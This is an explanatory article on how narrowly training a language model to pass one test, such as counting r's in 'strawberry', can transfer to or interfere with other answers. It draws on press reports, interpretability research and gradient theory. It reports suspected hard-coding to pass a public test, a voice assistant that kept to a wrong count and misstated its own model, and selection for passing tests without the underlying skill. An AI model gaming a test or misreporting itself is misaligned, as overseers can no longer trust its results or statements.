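# Does Training a Language Model to Pass One Narrow Test, Such as Counting Letters, Help or Harm Its Other Answers?

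## Fixing one answer in a network whose weights are shared

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that the network uses to process every input. When a model keeps getting one kind of question wrong, its developer can train it further on that question. The best-known narrow test of this kind is counting how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The extra training changes weights that the model also uses to answer every other question, so it may improve other answers, leave them unchanged or make them worse, and nobody can tell which by inspecting the weights.

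### The announcement of 28 April 2026

On 28 April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, posted the words "at long last" on the product's official X account. The screenshot below them, according to Phonandroid's *ChatGPT sait enfin combien il y a de “r” dans le mot*, a French report from the next day, showed ChatGPT finding all three r's in "strawberry". The post also claimed a second success, on a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. (Drive: the car has to come along.)

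A user named Nathan Espinoza replied "not so fast" and attached a screenshot in which ChatGPT found one r in "cranberry", which has three. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) reports a later test of both words on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. It answered three for "strawberry", which is right, and two for "cranberry". 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reports that ChatGPT kept answering one when asked repeatedly about "cranberry".

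For a letter-counting test, "cranberry" is about as similar to "strawberry" as a word can be, because both end in "berry" and contain three r's. A system would have passed on "cranberry" with either a general method for counting letters or just a habit of answering "three" when asked how many r's are in a word ending in "berry".

The two outlets got different results on the car wash question. 9to5Google found that ChatGPT now answered correctly, but GPT-5.5 still advised TechRadar's reporter to walk, as did Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answered that the car had to be there.

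The press guessed at a cause. TechRadar suggested that OpenAI might have hard-coded the answer for specific cases, 9to5Google reported a similar suspicion, and Phonandroid speculated that a change to ChatGPT's code covered only the word "strawberry". None of them cited anyone at OpenAI. They inferred the patch from the pattern of right and wrong answers, which several other causes would also produce.

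OpenAI did not settle the matter. Its post did not name the model, as the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua noted in *ChatGPT наконец-то может ответить на вопрос, который был ему не под силу* (2026). The 28 April entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* is about a menu for choosing models, and no entry for April or May mentions letters. OpenAI's separate log of changes to the models themselves, *Model Release Notes*, has no 2026 entry that mentions them either.

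### How the answer could have changed

One possibility is that the weights changed. GPT-5.5 had come out on 23 April, five days before the post, and it may count better than the previous model. The strawberry question may also have appeared very often in its training text. The question had long been a public joke, usually printed with the right answer, so a model could learn that one answer without anyone at OpenAI intending a patch.

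An easier way to change a chatbot's answers than retraining it is to edit the system prompt, a block of text that the company puts in front of each conversation. This leaves the weights unchanged. According to *System prompts*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, the company updates this text periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API, which programmers use to call the model directly.

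Anthropic has treated letter counting in just this way. Simon Willison (simonw, 2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, pointed out that the prompt for Claude 3.7 had told the model to number each letter before giving a count. Anthropic dropped the instruction for Claude 4. Willison then asked Claude Sonnet 4 the strawberry question in the app and through the API, and got the right answer both times. *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities* (Breunig, 2025) concludes that such instructions are hot-fixes, used until the company can train the next model to behave properly without them. This is plausible, but it is Breunig's inference, and another of Willison's trials fits it badly. Anthropic had removed an instruction about altered versions of classic riddles at the same time, and Sonnet 4 still failed an altered riddle, even after Willison restored the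 instruction.

OpenAI also changes its models' behaviour through instructions. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational with a change it logged as a "Personality System Prompt Update".

Routing could also explain different answers to "strawberry" and "cranberry". In April 2026 users could let ChatGPT switch automatically between the fast Instant model and the slower Thinking model, so the two questions could have gone to different models without either model having been changed. On 22 April OpenAI had also introduced "Fast answers", for common questions where ChatGPT already has "a high-confidence answer ready". A prepared answer to the strawberry question would amount to hard-coding, which is close to what the press guessed. However, OpenAI's examples were the Seven Wonders of the World and the football team with the most Super Bowl titles, and there is no evidence that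 the feature ever handled letter counts.

Finally, part of the pattern may be noise. A chatbot normally chooses each piece of its answer partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. TechRadar's reporter describes only one exchange about "cranberry", which is weak evidence about GPT-5.5. The testers may also have used different models. ChatGPT's default was GPT-5.3 Instant until 5 May, so Espinoza's "one" may have come from that model and the reporter's "two" from GPT-5.5. Chance alone is a less likely explanation for 9to5Google getting the same wrong answer repeatedly.

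The hard-coding guess may still be right, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any narrow training took place, so the strawberry case cannot serve as an example of what such training does.

### Failures after April

Large products were still miscounting letters in late May 2026, when users shared screenshots of errors in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Divya (2026), writing for the Indian site Techlusive, lists several, including counts of two m's in "Gemini" and one o in "Gmail". Google reportedly called counting within words a known challenge for language models and said it was working on a fix.

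*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clip of ChatGPT's voice mode that spread widely in September. The voice spelled out "seventeen", counted three e's instead of four, and repeated that count after every correction. It also said its underlying model was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate to a stronger model but had not done so here. In April, Willison (2026) had similarly described the voice mode of the time as running on a much older and weaker model than people assume.

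These reports show that the failure continued after the announcement, but not that it persists in OpenAI's strongest text models, since neither Google's summaries nor GPT-Live-1 is one of them. The claim "ChatGPT can't count letters" is about a product, which may answer from any of several sets of weights.

### What training changes

Software cuts text into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, before a language model processes it. The model receives each token as one unit rather than as a row of letters, which is a large part of why counting letters is hard for it.

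Developers first train a model on a huge body of text. Training it further on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is narrow when all the examples belong to a single task or kind of question.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the answers. The model gets the question about "strawberry" with the answer "three", and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely.

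In reinforcement learning, the developer instead provides a grader that scores many of the model's own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the final number, an attempt that spells the word out and counts correctly gets the same score as a lucky guess, and training makes both more likely.

People may use the strawberry question only to find out how good a model is, or a developer may use the result to decide which weight changes to make or keep, for example by rewarding right answers during training or by releasing whichever version passes. In the second case the question is a fitness test, and a pass is weaker evidence that the model is good, because the developer has selected for passing.

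Experimenters test models on held-out inputs, which did not appear in training, because only these can show whether a model has learned anything beyond the examples it saw. "Cranberry" looks like a held-out input for a model trained on "strawberry", but outsiders cannot be sure because they do not know what OpenAI trained on.

### One rule in a program, one change in a network

Suppose an ordinary program miscounts the r's in "strawberry". A programmer can add a line that returns 3 if the word is "strawberry". This fix is crude, and it leaves the answers for all other words unchanged, whether right or wrong. A better fix is a loop that goes through any word letter by letter and adds one at each r. In both cases, a reader can tell from the code which words the change affects.

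A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so it has no separate entry for "strawberry" that a developer could edit. (Some designs send each token through only part of the network, but every part still serves a vast number of different inputs.) A developer who adjusts weights to correct the number of r's in "strawberry" from two to three also changes weights used to translate French and write code. How much those other answers shift depends on how closely this adjustment lines up with the weight changes that would alter them.

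The weights are also hard to interpret. OpenAI can print every weight it has, but the printout would not show which numbers handle spelling and which handle politeness. Researchers can slowly work out the role of some parts by experiment, but they cannot look at a proposed change and tell what it will do, as the programmer could with the extra line.

The day after its strawberry post, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its account of why its models had started to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT users could choose at the time among several personalities, and OpenAI had trained one of them, "Nerdy", with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

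OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in place, but it found that creature words also rose without those instructions during training, by nearly the same relative proportion as with them. Nerdy responses still contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, though they made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses.

Shared weights probably do not explain all of the spread. OpenAI describes a second route, in which developers collect a model's outputs, including those that mention goblins, and use them as target answers in later supervised fine-tuning. It found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5. The company mentions no comparison run without the reward, which would be the cleanest test. Still, the parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instructions would be expected if a reward in one setting changes weights used in all settings.

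The case also suggests how hard it is to trace a behavior to its source in an opaque network. Even with the weights, the training data and the reward, OpenAI needed months to find the cause of a verbal tic. It first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, when "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT. It found the link to the Nerdy personality only with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and by the time it had traced the root cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company fell back on an instruction. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the system prompt for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool told the model, twice, not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

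### What training on one word can do

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the strawberry question until it answers "three" every time. This could have four different results.

- The model has memorised the answer. It gives "three" for "strawberry", perhaps only in wordings close to the training examples, and counts the letters of other words exactly as badly as before.
- The skill has spread to other words. The model now counts correctly in "cranberry", "seventeen" and words that nobody thought to include.
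- The skill has spread to related tasks, such as spelling a word backwards or finding its fifth letter, because the training strengthened something that these tasks also rely on.
- Other answers have got worse. The damage may be close by, as when a model starts to find three r's in "blueberry", which has two. It may also turn up far away, in arithmetic or in tone.

Researchers call it transfer when training improves performance on inputs or tasks outside the training set, and interference when it lowers that performance. When interference wipes out an earlier ability, they call it catastrophic forgetting.

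The same training run can produce more than one of these results. For example, a model might get better at counting letters in every word and worse at arithmetic. The model passes the strawberry question in all four outcomes, so a tester can't use that question to distinguish them. The tester would need to try other words, other tasks that depend on letters, and a broad set of questions unrelated to letters, all both before and after the training. In April 2026, users tried one other word, and only after the training.

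## How language models count letters and what a counting test measures

Whether training a model to count the letters in "strawberry" also helps it with "cranberry" depends partly on why it failed. If the model has no information about the letters in its tokens, it would have to learn them from the training, perhaps one word at a time. If it has that information but fails to use it, a small change might correct its answers for many words. Several research groups have looked inside models to find out which explanation is closer to the truth.

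### From the word to the answer

Suppose a user asks how many r's are in "strawberry". *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) lists the word's tokens for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o as "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives each token as an entry number in a fixed vocabulary, and the number for "berry" does not indicate that the token contains two r's.

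The model then replaces each entry number with a long list of numbers, called the token's embedding. Embeddings are weights like any others, and they come to hold information about spelling even though nobody writes it into them. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) examined 16 models with public weights and 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They placed each word in a sentence that asks nothing about it, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', and tried to recover facts about its letters from the model's internal numbers at the word's own tokens. In all 16 models, they could recover the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter better than they could from cruder information, such as the word's length or an unordered list of its letters. About 70% of this advantage was already in the embeddings, before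 the model had done any processing.

Next, the embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both add their results to a list of numbers at each token, which is the model's internal state at that token. At the last token of the question, the model turns the final state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. If "3" is the most probable next token, the model will usually answer "3".

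A correct direct answer therefore takes several steps. The model's internal state has to represent one r in "raw" and two in "berry". The attention heads have to combine these counts and carry the total to the end of the question, where it has to score higher than the other candidate answers. The model can go wrong at any step.

### Looking for the count inside the model

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tried to locate the failure. They gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The 10,000 test items were balanced so that the right answer was 1, 2 and 3 equally often. They tested six base models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, and a version of each tuned to follow instructions. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

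The base models scored close to 33%, which is what random guessing would get. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to nearly everything, while the LLaMA models spread their answers about evenly over the three counts, whatever the word. The instruction-tuned versions scored around 40%, and most of them alternated between "1" and "2". Datta and colleagues call this close to random, but a strategy that ignored the word would get 33% on a balanced test, so the tuned models' answers must depend on the word a little.

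To test whether the models held the right count anyway, the researchers used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states. Researchers run the model on many words, record its state at a chosen layer and token, and fit the classifier to predict a count, such as the number of e's in the word, from that state alone. The model's own weights don't change. If the probe then gets the count right for words that were not in its training data, the states must contain information that correlates with the count.

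The probes found the information in Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. On individual tokens, they were more than 90% accurate in the early layers. Accuracy stayed above 80% at the last token of a word, where the model needs to have combined the word's tokens, but fell below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The probes also worked on words that the model then got wrong. Some information is apparently lost on the way to the answer position, but Datta and colleagues judge this loss moderate and place the main failure later.

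Their evidence for that comes from a technique called the logit lens. The model normally converts only its final state into probabilities for the next token. The researchers applied the same conversion to its earlier states, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer. The gap between the probability of the answer the model eventually gave and the probability of the right one widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final feed-forward block shifted about 8% of the probability away from the right answer, the attention heads in the same layer about 9%, and the feed-forward block one layer earlier about 4%. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5%, came from the final feed-forward block. Datta and colleagues describe these components as suppressing a correct count in favour of the model's stock answer.

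The researchers averaged this measurement over about 100 samples, all of which the model answered wrongly. They were bound to find a widening gap, because the wrong answer has to overtake the right one somewhere. The informative result is that the gap widens so late and in so few components.

Probes and the logit lens show what a state contains, and neither shows what the answer depends on. For that the researchers used activation patching. Take two prompts with different right answers, one asking for the a's in "apple" (one) and the other for the p's in "apple" (two). The researchers run the first prompt and save the model's internal states. They then run the second prompt, but at one chosen place, such as the output of a single attention head, they overwrite the state with the saved one and let the model finish. If the model now leans towards "1", the answer depends on information at that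 place. They measure the lean as the score of the first prompt's right answer minus the average score of its two strongest rivals, and compute:

share restored = (lean after patching − lean on second prompt) / (lean on first prompt − lean on second prompt)

For example, if the lean is 2 on the first prompt, −1 on the second and 0.5 after patching, the patch has restored 1.5 of the 3-point gap, or half. A negative share means inserting the saved output makes the right answer less likely.

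Datta and colleagues found no attention head specialised in carrying letter information to the answer. Small restorations, under 5%, were scattered over many layers. One head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a negative share of 10 to 15%, which fits the logit-lens result. They patched only pairs in which the model leaned towards the right answer on the first prompt, so these results cover only cases where counting partly worked.

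The pattern was the same in the larger and instruction-tuned models. The study did not include models above 9 billion parameters or test whether fine-tuning would reduce the errors.

### Whether tokens are to blame

The usual explanation for miscounting is tokenisation. In this account, which Fu and colleagues attribute to Shin and Kaneko, a model handles a letter only when that letter is a token by itself, so it gets little practice with letters in training. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) go further in *One Byte, One Token*, writing that tokens make spelling "invisible to the model".

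In December 2024, Fu and colleagues reported checking the explanation against the errors eight models made when asked how many times each letter appeared in each of 10,000 randomly chosen words. The best model, GPT-4o, made at least one mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the models did so in more than half. Common words were no easier than rare ones. Errors were more strongly correlated with the number of repeated letters in a word (its length minus its number of different letters) than with its number of tokens. The correlations were 0.45 to 0.72 for repeats and 0.14 to 0.30 for tokens, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

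Their most direct test used letters that occur exactly twice in a word. The models failed about equally often whether the two occurrences were in the same token or in different tokens. They also rarely reported letters that were not in the word. Fu and colleagues conclude that models can identify letters but cannot count them, and that tokenisation is not the main problem. Xu and Ma had challenged the tokenisation account earlier in 2024 with their own tests.

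This evidence suggests that where the cuts fall matters little, but the model received multi-letter chunks in both halves of the comparison, so the test can't show what would happen without chunks. Good results on letters that occur once are also ambiguous, because a habit of answering "one" would produce them too. Fu and colleagues raise the possibility that models have learned to answer "zero" or "one" because most letters have one of those counts in a given word. When a letter occurred two or three times, most of the wrong answers were too low, as we would expect from such a habit.

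A better test would remove the chunks. Zhang and colleagues converted an existing 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, to read one byte at a time. A byte is the basic unit of stored text, and each English letter takes up one. They cut the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, kept the layers between input and output, and then continued training all the weights so that the model could adapt to its new input.

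When answering directly, the converted model did better than the original at most operations on English letters. Its score rose from 37.2% to 71.2% for substituting letters and from 21.2% to 44.2% for inserting them. Swapping two letters remained hard (11.0% before and 22.5% after). These results support the tokenisation account up to a point. However, the original model could already spell out English words almost perfectly (100% on one test set and 99.5% on another), so calling letters "invisible" to it is too strong. It had learned which letters its tokens contain but had trouble manipulating them.

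Zhang and colleagues tested counting only on Chinese characters. The original model got 12.0% right when answering directly, and the byte version got 36.5%. These results are weaker evidence about counting letters in "strawberry" than they might seem, because a Chinese character takes three bytes, so the byte model still did not receive each character as a single unit. The original model often did, since 64% of its tokens in ordinary Chinese text are single characters, but it still failed most of the time.

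Some of the improvement may come from the byte model's extra training rather than from its use of bytes. Part of that training used dictionary material written to teach the model how characters are made up, and the researchers did not give the original model the same material for comparison.

### Counting directly and counting in writing

If models miscounted letters only because tokens hide them, they should count well when each letter arrives separately. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) ran such an experiment, though they designed it to answer a different question. They showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked at the end which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, split about 22 to 18.

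The task needs only one running number, which starts at zero, rises by one for each A and falls by one for each B. Its sign at the end gives the answer. When the models had to answer immediately, the probability they gave to the right letter was on average about as low as an uninformed guess would give, and slightly lower in most conditions. This measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the share of right answers may have been somewhat above half. The researchers also estimated how much each position in the sequence influenced the answer. Every position has the same influence in correct counting, but in the models' immediate answers the last few letters had far more influence than the rest, and the letters in the middle had very little.

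Xue and colleagues then gave the same models the same conversation but let them write out their reasoning before answering, a mode that many current models have and their developers call thinking. The right answer became much more probable, and the positions influenced the answer almost equally. The weights and input were identical in both conditions, so the improvement must come from what the model did between the last letter and its answer.

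In the selected examples of reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters in order, wrote down intermediate counts, and sometimes checked them. When the models produced the final answer, their attention heads drew partly on these written counts but still attended mostly to the first and last letters of the original sequence, as they did in direct answers. The improvement is therefore not explained by the heads attending more evenly to the letters at that stage. Xue and colleagues think that writing creates a count the model did not have before. They did not probe the model's internal states for an existing count, so they cannot rule out that writing only helped the model report one it had already formed.

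*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined internal states during a related task, counting records scattered through a long passage. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, the attention heads at the answer position spread their attention over all the records at once, and a simple classifier could tell the running count from the states at the records only 46% of the time. When the model listed the records one by one, its heads focused on the next record at each step, and the same kind of classifier was right 98% of the time. In short passages, the median accuracy of direct answers across 12 groups of models was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

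Records are much longer than letters, but listing should help for the same reason. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each token. To answer "3" directly, it has to find the letters in each token, add them up and select the answer in a single pass through those layers. If it first writes "s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y", each letter becomes separate text that the model takes in again as input, along with the running count. Each step then only requires copying the next letter and perhaps adding one. The model has to spell the word first, which the 27-billion-parameter model did almost perfectly. With thinking switched on, that model's score for counting Chinese characters rose from 12% to 93% before any conversion to bytes.

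The instruction in Claude 3.7's system prompt to number each letter worked this way, and developers can also train models to write out such steps. The more letters there are, the longer the reasoning gets, and the model can still make mistakes. Shan and colleagues approximate the chance of a correct count as (1 − γ)^N, where N is the number of steps and γ is the chance of a slip at each step, assuming slips are independent. If γ is 1%, a model would count the letters in a ten-letter word correctly about 90% of the time.

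Direct counting and written-out counting are therefore different skills, and a model can count in writing without being able to count directly. Rewarding correct answers to the strawberry question may strengthen either skill, depending on whether the model can write before it answers. Xue and colleagues also tested whether practice alone would improve direct answers. They had models play ten games in one conversation and told them after each game whether they had been right. The models' answers got worse and more confident. The experiment didn't change the models' weights, so it doesn't show whether training could teach a model to count directly.

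### What a pass shows

A model can also give the right number without counting in either way. "Strawberry" contains eight different letters, and seven of them occur exactly once. A model that always answered "one" would score 88% if a tester asked about each of the eight letters. It would score 33% on a test like that of Datta and colleagues, where the answers one, two and three are equally common. Researchers call a cue or habit of this kind a shortcut. A score means little without knowing the test's floor, which is the score a model can reach through shortcuts without having the skill.

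Balancing the answers removes the most obvious shortcut, but it can create others. Acharya and colleagues found this in their first counting task, which had similar numbers of items for each count. Words with high counts were long, since a letter can hardly occur three times in a short word. Word length alone predicted the right answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer. The study tested probes rather than the models' own answers, but the same problem applies to both. Probes of the models' internal states predicted the count better than the shortcuts did for only 2 of the 16 models.

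They then used equal numbers of items for each combination of length and count, which removed the length cue, but the floor was still 61%. Guessing from the queried letter alone was right 46% of the time, because about half of the items with a count of three asked about the letter e. Using the number of repeats in the word instead raised this to 59%, because any letter in a word without repeats must have a count of one.

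In the final design, every word has exactly two repeats, meaning its total number of letters is two more than its number of different letters. "Balloon" has two l's and one b, and "cranberry" has three r's and one c, but both have two repeats, so knowing the number of repeats no longer reveals how many times a particular letter appears. The researchers also evened out which letters they asked about. The best remaining shortcut, based on which letters the word contains, scored 40.4%. The probes now beat the floor in 14 of the 16 models when the prompt included three example sentences, and in all 16 when it included none.

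This history bears on the claim that models compute the right count and then suppress it. Datta and colleagues also trained their probes on equal numbers of words for each count, where enough words were available, so longer words would tend to have higher counts. They argue that their probes could not have memorised anything, since no word appeared in both training and testing, but a probe that picks up on word length would work on new words too. Part of their 80% may therefore reflect length. On the two redesigned counting tasks of Acharya and colleagues, the probes were about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, in both small and large models, which suggests that the gap is real but smaller. Even this gap may not be unused ability, because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the model saw three.

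Scores can also depend on details unrelated to letters. Acharya and colleagues found that without examples in the prompt, the larger models tended to continue the sentence instead of answering, so the researchers scored the models' answers only on prompts with three examples. At one stage, a mistake in their software made it read the wrong token for one family of models, so Gemma-2-9B appeared to name the first letter of a word correctly 9.8% of the time when it actually did so every time.

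Then there is luck in the choice of words. Suppose a model counts correctly in 70% of 500 randomly chosen words. The standard error, which measures how much such a score typically varies from one random sample to another, is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500, or about 2 percentage points. The model's accuracy on all words of this kind is then probably between 66% and 74%. To compare a model before and after training, a tester who used a fresh sample of 500 words each time would need a difference of almost 6 points to be reasonably sure of a change. (Using the same words both times usually allows a finer comparison.)

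This calculation covers only the luck of drawing words from one list, with one wording of the question. *Can we count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) reports that results also shift with trivial changes of wording or items. Ball, Chen and Herley use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of treating one choice of wording and items as if it stood for all of them. A score of 70% with a standard error of 2 points can be precise for one list but of little use for predicting the score on another.

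### What each explanation predicts for training

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on counting questions for some words and then tests it on others. If the model already holds usable counts but its last layers suppress them, training only has to weaken that suppression. The same late components handle every word, so answers should improve for many words that weren't in the training data. If training only stores answers, it should help with few other words.

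The probe results also suggest roughly how much training should improve accuracy. If training only helped the models use the information that Acharya and colleagues' probes recovered beyond the models' own answers, accuracy on new words would rise by roughly 10 to 15 points. If no learned shortcut worked on the new words, a much larger rise would suggest that the model had learned a better way to count or had learned to write the letters out.

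## How one weight update changes the answers to other inputs

A formula approximates how one small training update to a model's shared weights affects any other answer. It also shows how the same update can improve the model's answer about one word and worsen its answer about another.

### The rule for one small step

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong an answer is. For a language model, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

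The gradient of the loss on an example x, written g(x), has one entry for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased and the others stayed the same. The simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, moves every weight against its entry:

new weights = old weights − η g(x)

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

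Now take a second example, x′, with its own gradient g(x′) at the same weights. If the step is small, the loss on x′ changes by the rate for each weight times the distance that weight moved, added up over all the weights. The first weight moved by −η g₁(x), the second by −η g₂(x), and so on, so:

change in loss on x′ ≈ −η [g₁(x)g₁(x′) + g₂(x)g₂(x′) + …] = −η g(x)·g(x′)

The sum in brackets is the dot product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the step on x also lowers the loss on x′, and if it is negative, the step raises it. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines the first case as transfer and the second as interference. If the dot product is zero, there is neither, at least to this degree of approximation.

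Under this rule, the dot product of a gradient with itself is a sum of squares, so a small enough step always improves the example it trains on, unless the gradient is zero. The effect is also symmetric, so if a step on "strawberry" harms "outlaw", an equally small step on "outlaw" harms "strawberry" by the same amount. If two examples depend on entirely separate weights, the dot product is zero, and training on one does not affect the other. Riemer and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which sharing fewer weights limits both interference and transfer.

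Anyone with access to the weights can compute these dot products. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, did so mostly for image classifiers, comparing the gradients of pairs of images with the weights frozen at various stages of training. They trained one network to sort photographs into 100 classes, which the dataset's makers had also grouped into sets of five related classes. Although the training used only the 100 individual labels, the gradients agreed more for images from related classes than for images from unrelated ones, and most for images from the same class.

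This agreement changed during training. In a network that sorted pictures of clothing, a step on one image at first helped only other images of the same class, but later helped other classes too. Once a network began to overfit, still improving on its training images but no longer on new ones, the agreement fell towards zero even within a class. Fort and colleagues think the network was by then learning details specific to single images. If language models behave similarly, continuing to train one on "strawberry" after it has learned the useful part should help less and less with other words.

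The same quantity has several names. Fort and colleagues call it stiffness, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) uses "interference" for any influence of one update on other inputs, helpful or not. Researchers who correct single facts in language models have measured it as gradient similarity.

### A toy counter

The following letter counter is invented and far simpler than a language model. It has one weight for each token, which stands for the number of r's in that token. To count the r's in a word, it adds up the weights of the word's tokens and rounds the total. Its weights are:

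- str: 0.6
- aw: 0
- berry: 1.4
- cran: 0.9
- blue: 0
- outl: 0.2

For "strawberry" (str + aw + berry), the total is 2.0, but the right count is 3. Let the error be the total minus the right count, and let the loss be ½(error)². The gradient then equals the error for each token in the word and zero for every other token. For "strawberry" the error is −1, so a step with learning rate η = 1/3 adds 1/3 to each of the weights for str, aw and berry. The new total is 3.0, which is correct.

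The step also changes the totals of other words that contain any of these tokens:

| Word | Right count | Total before | Total after | Dot product with "strawberry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry | 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| cranberry | 3 | 2.3 | 2.63 | 0.7 |
| blueberry | 2 | 1.4 | 1.73 | 0.6 |
| straw | 1 | 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.8 |
| outlaw | 0 | 0.2 | 0.53 | −0.2 |

After rounding, the answer for "cranberry" goes from 2 to 3 and the answer for "blueberry" goes from 1 to 2, so both are now right. The answer for "straw" stays right, but the answer for "outlaw" goes from 0 to 1, which is wrong.

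The dot products predict the direction of every change in the loss. "Cranberry" shares the token berry with "strawberry", and both totals were too low, so their gradients have the same sign for berry, and raising its weight lowers the loss on both words. "Outlaw" shares aw, but its total was already slightly too high, so its gradient for aw has the opposite sign, and raising that weight increases its loss. A word with none of the three tokens would have a dot product of zero and keep its old total.

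The step harms "outlaw" because of how it divides the correction among tokens. The counter was one r short on "strawberry", but that error doesn't show which token's value was wrong. The step raised the values for "berry" and "aw" by the same amount, although only "berry" was too low, at 1.4 instead of 2, and "aw" was already correct.

The toy example also shows that the rule applies to the loss, which can change without changing the answer. The loss on "straw" fell from 0.08 to about 0.04, but a tester who looked only at the rounded answer would have seen no change.

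### What five right answers leave open

A developer who noticed the mistake on "outlaw" might train on all five words until the counter fits each of them exactly. The weights then have to satisfy five equations:

- str + aw + berry = 3
- cran + berry = 3
- blue + berry = 2
- str + aw = 1
- outl + aw = 0

The first and fourth equations together give berry = 2, so cran = 1 and blue = 0, which are the true counts. But the other equations only give str = 1 − aw and outl = −aw, and aw can be any number. The counter is right about every token if aw is 0. If aw is 1, then str is 0 and outl is −1, and the counter still gets all five words right. But it would count one r in "jaw", even if its weight for the token j were correctly 0.

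More training on the same five words would not help, because no step on them changes the quantity aw − str − outl. Steps on "strawberry" and "straw" change aw and str by equal amounts, steps on "outlaw" change aw and outl by equal amounts, and the other two words use none of these tokens. The final value of aw therefore depends on its starting value. Starting from the weights listed above, training would end with aw at about 0.07, and the answer for "jaw" would be right. If aw had started at 1.5, it would end at about 0.57, and the answer for "jaw" would be wrong, even though all five training words would still be right. A language model has billions of weights, so training on a short list of words leaves many more combinations of them undetermined.

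Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, argue that selecting for a result need not produce something that pursues that result. Their example is that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans use contraception. They are concerned with whether AI systems will share human aims, but the argument also implies that a model selected for passing a test need not have the skill the test was meant to measure. One reply is that training is more like selective breeding, because developers choose both the test and the situations in which the model faces it. Breeders selected dogs for good behaviour around people and largely got it. Gradient descent is also more precise than breeding, since it computes an adjustment for every weight, while breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear. This is a fair reply to the general pessimism, but the precision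 applies only to the examples in the training set, which is why the toy counter's adjustment was exact for "strawberry" and still spoiled its answer for "outlaw".

### Three factors in a language model

A language model does not produce a total that training can nudge upwards. It scores "2" and "3" as separate candidates. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break down the effect of one step for models of this kind. After a step on question x with right answer y, the log-probabilities of all candidate answers to another question x′ change by about:

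−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The factors are easiest to follow from right to left.

**G is the error on the trained question.** It lists the model's probability for each candidate minus the target, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. Suppose the only candidates are "1", "2" and "3", and the model gives them 20%, 50% and 30% on "strawberry" (these numbers and those below are invented). Then G is (0.2, 0.5, −0.7). Because of the minus sign in the formula, the step pushes "3" up and the other two down. As the model becomes more certain of the right answer, G shrinks and so does the push.

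**K measures how similar the two questions are to the network.** Each entry is the dot product of two gradients, one for a candidate's score on x′ and one for a candidate's score on x. K determines how much a push on the "strawberry" scores also changes the scores for another word. Researchers call it the empirical neural tangent kernel. In the simplest case, K multiplies the push on every score by the same positive factor, so each score for the other word moves in the same direction as it does for "strawberry". If that factor times η is 0.1, the scores for "cranberry" change by −0.02, −0.05 and +0.07.

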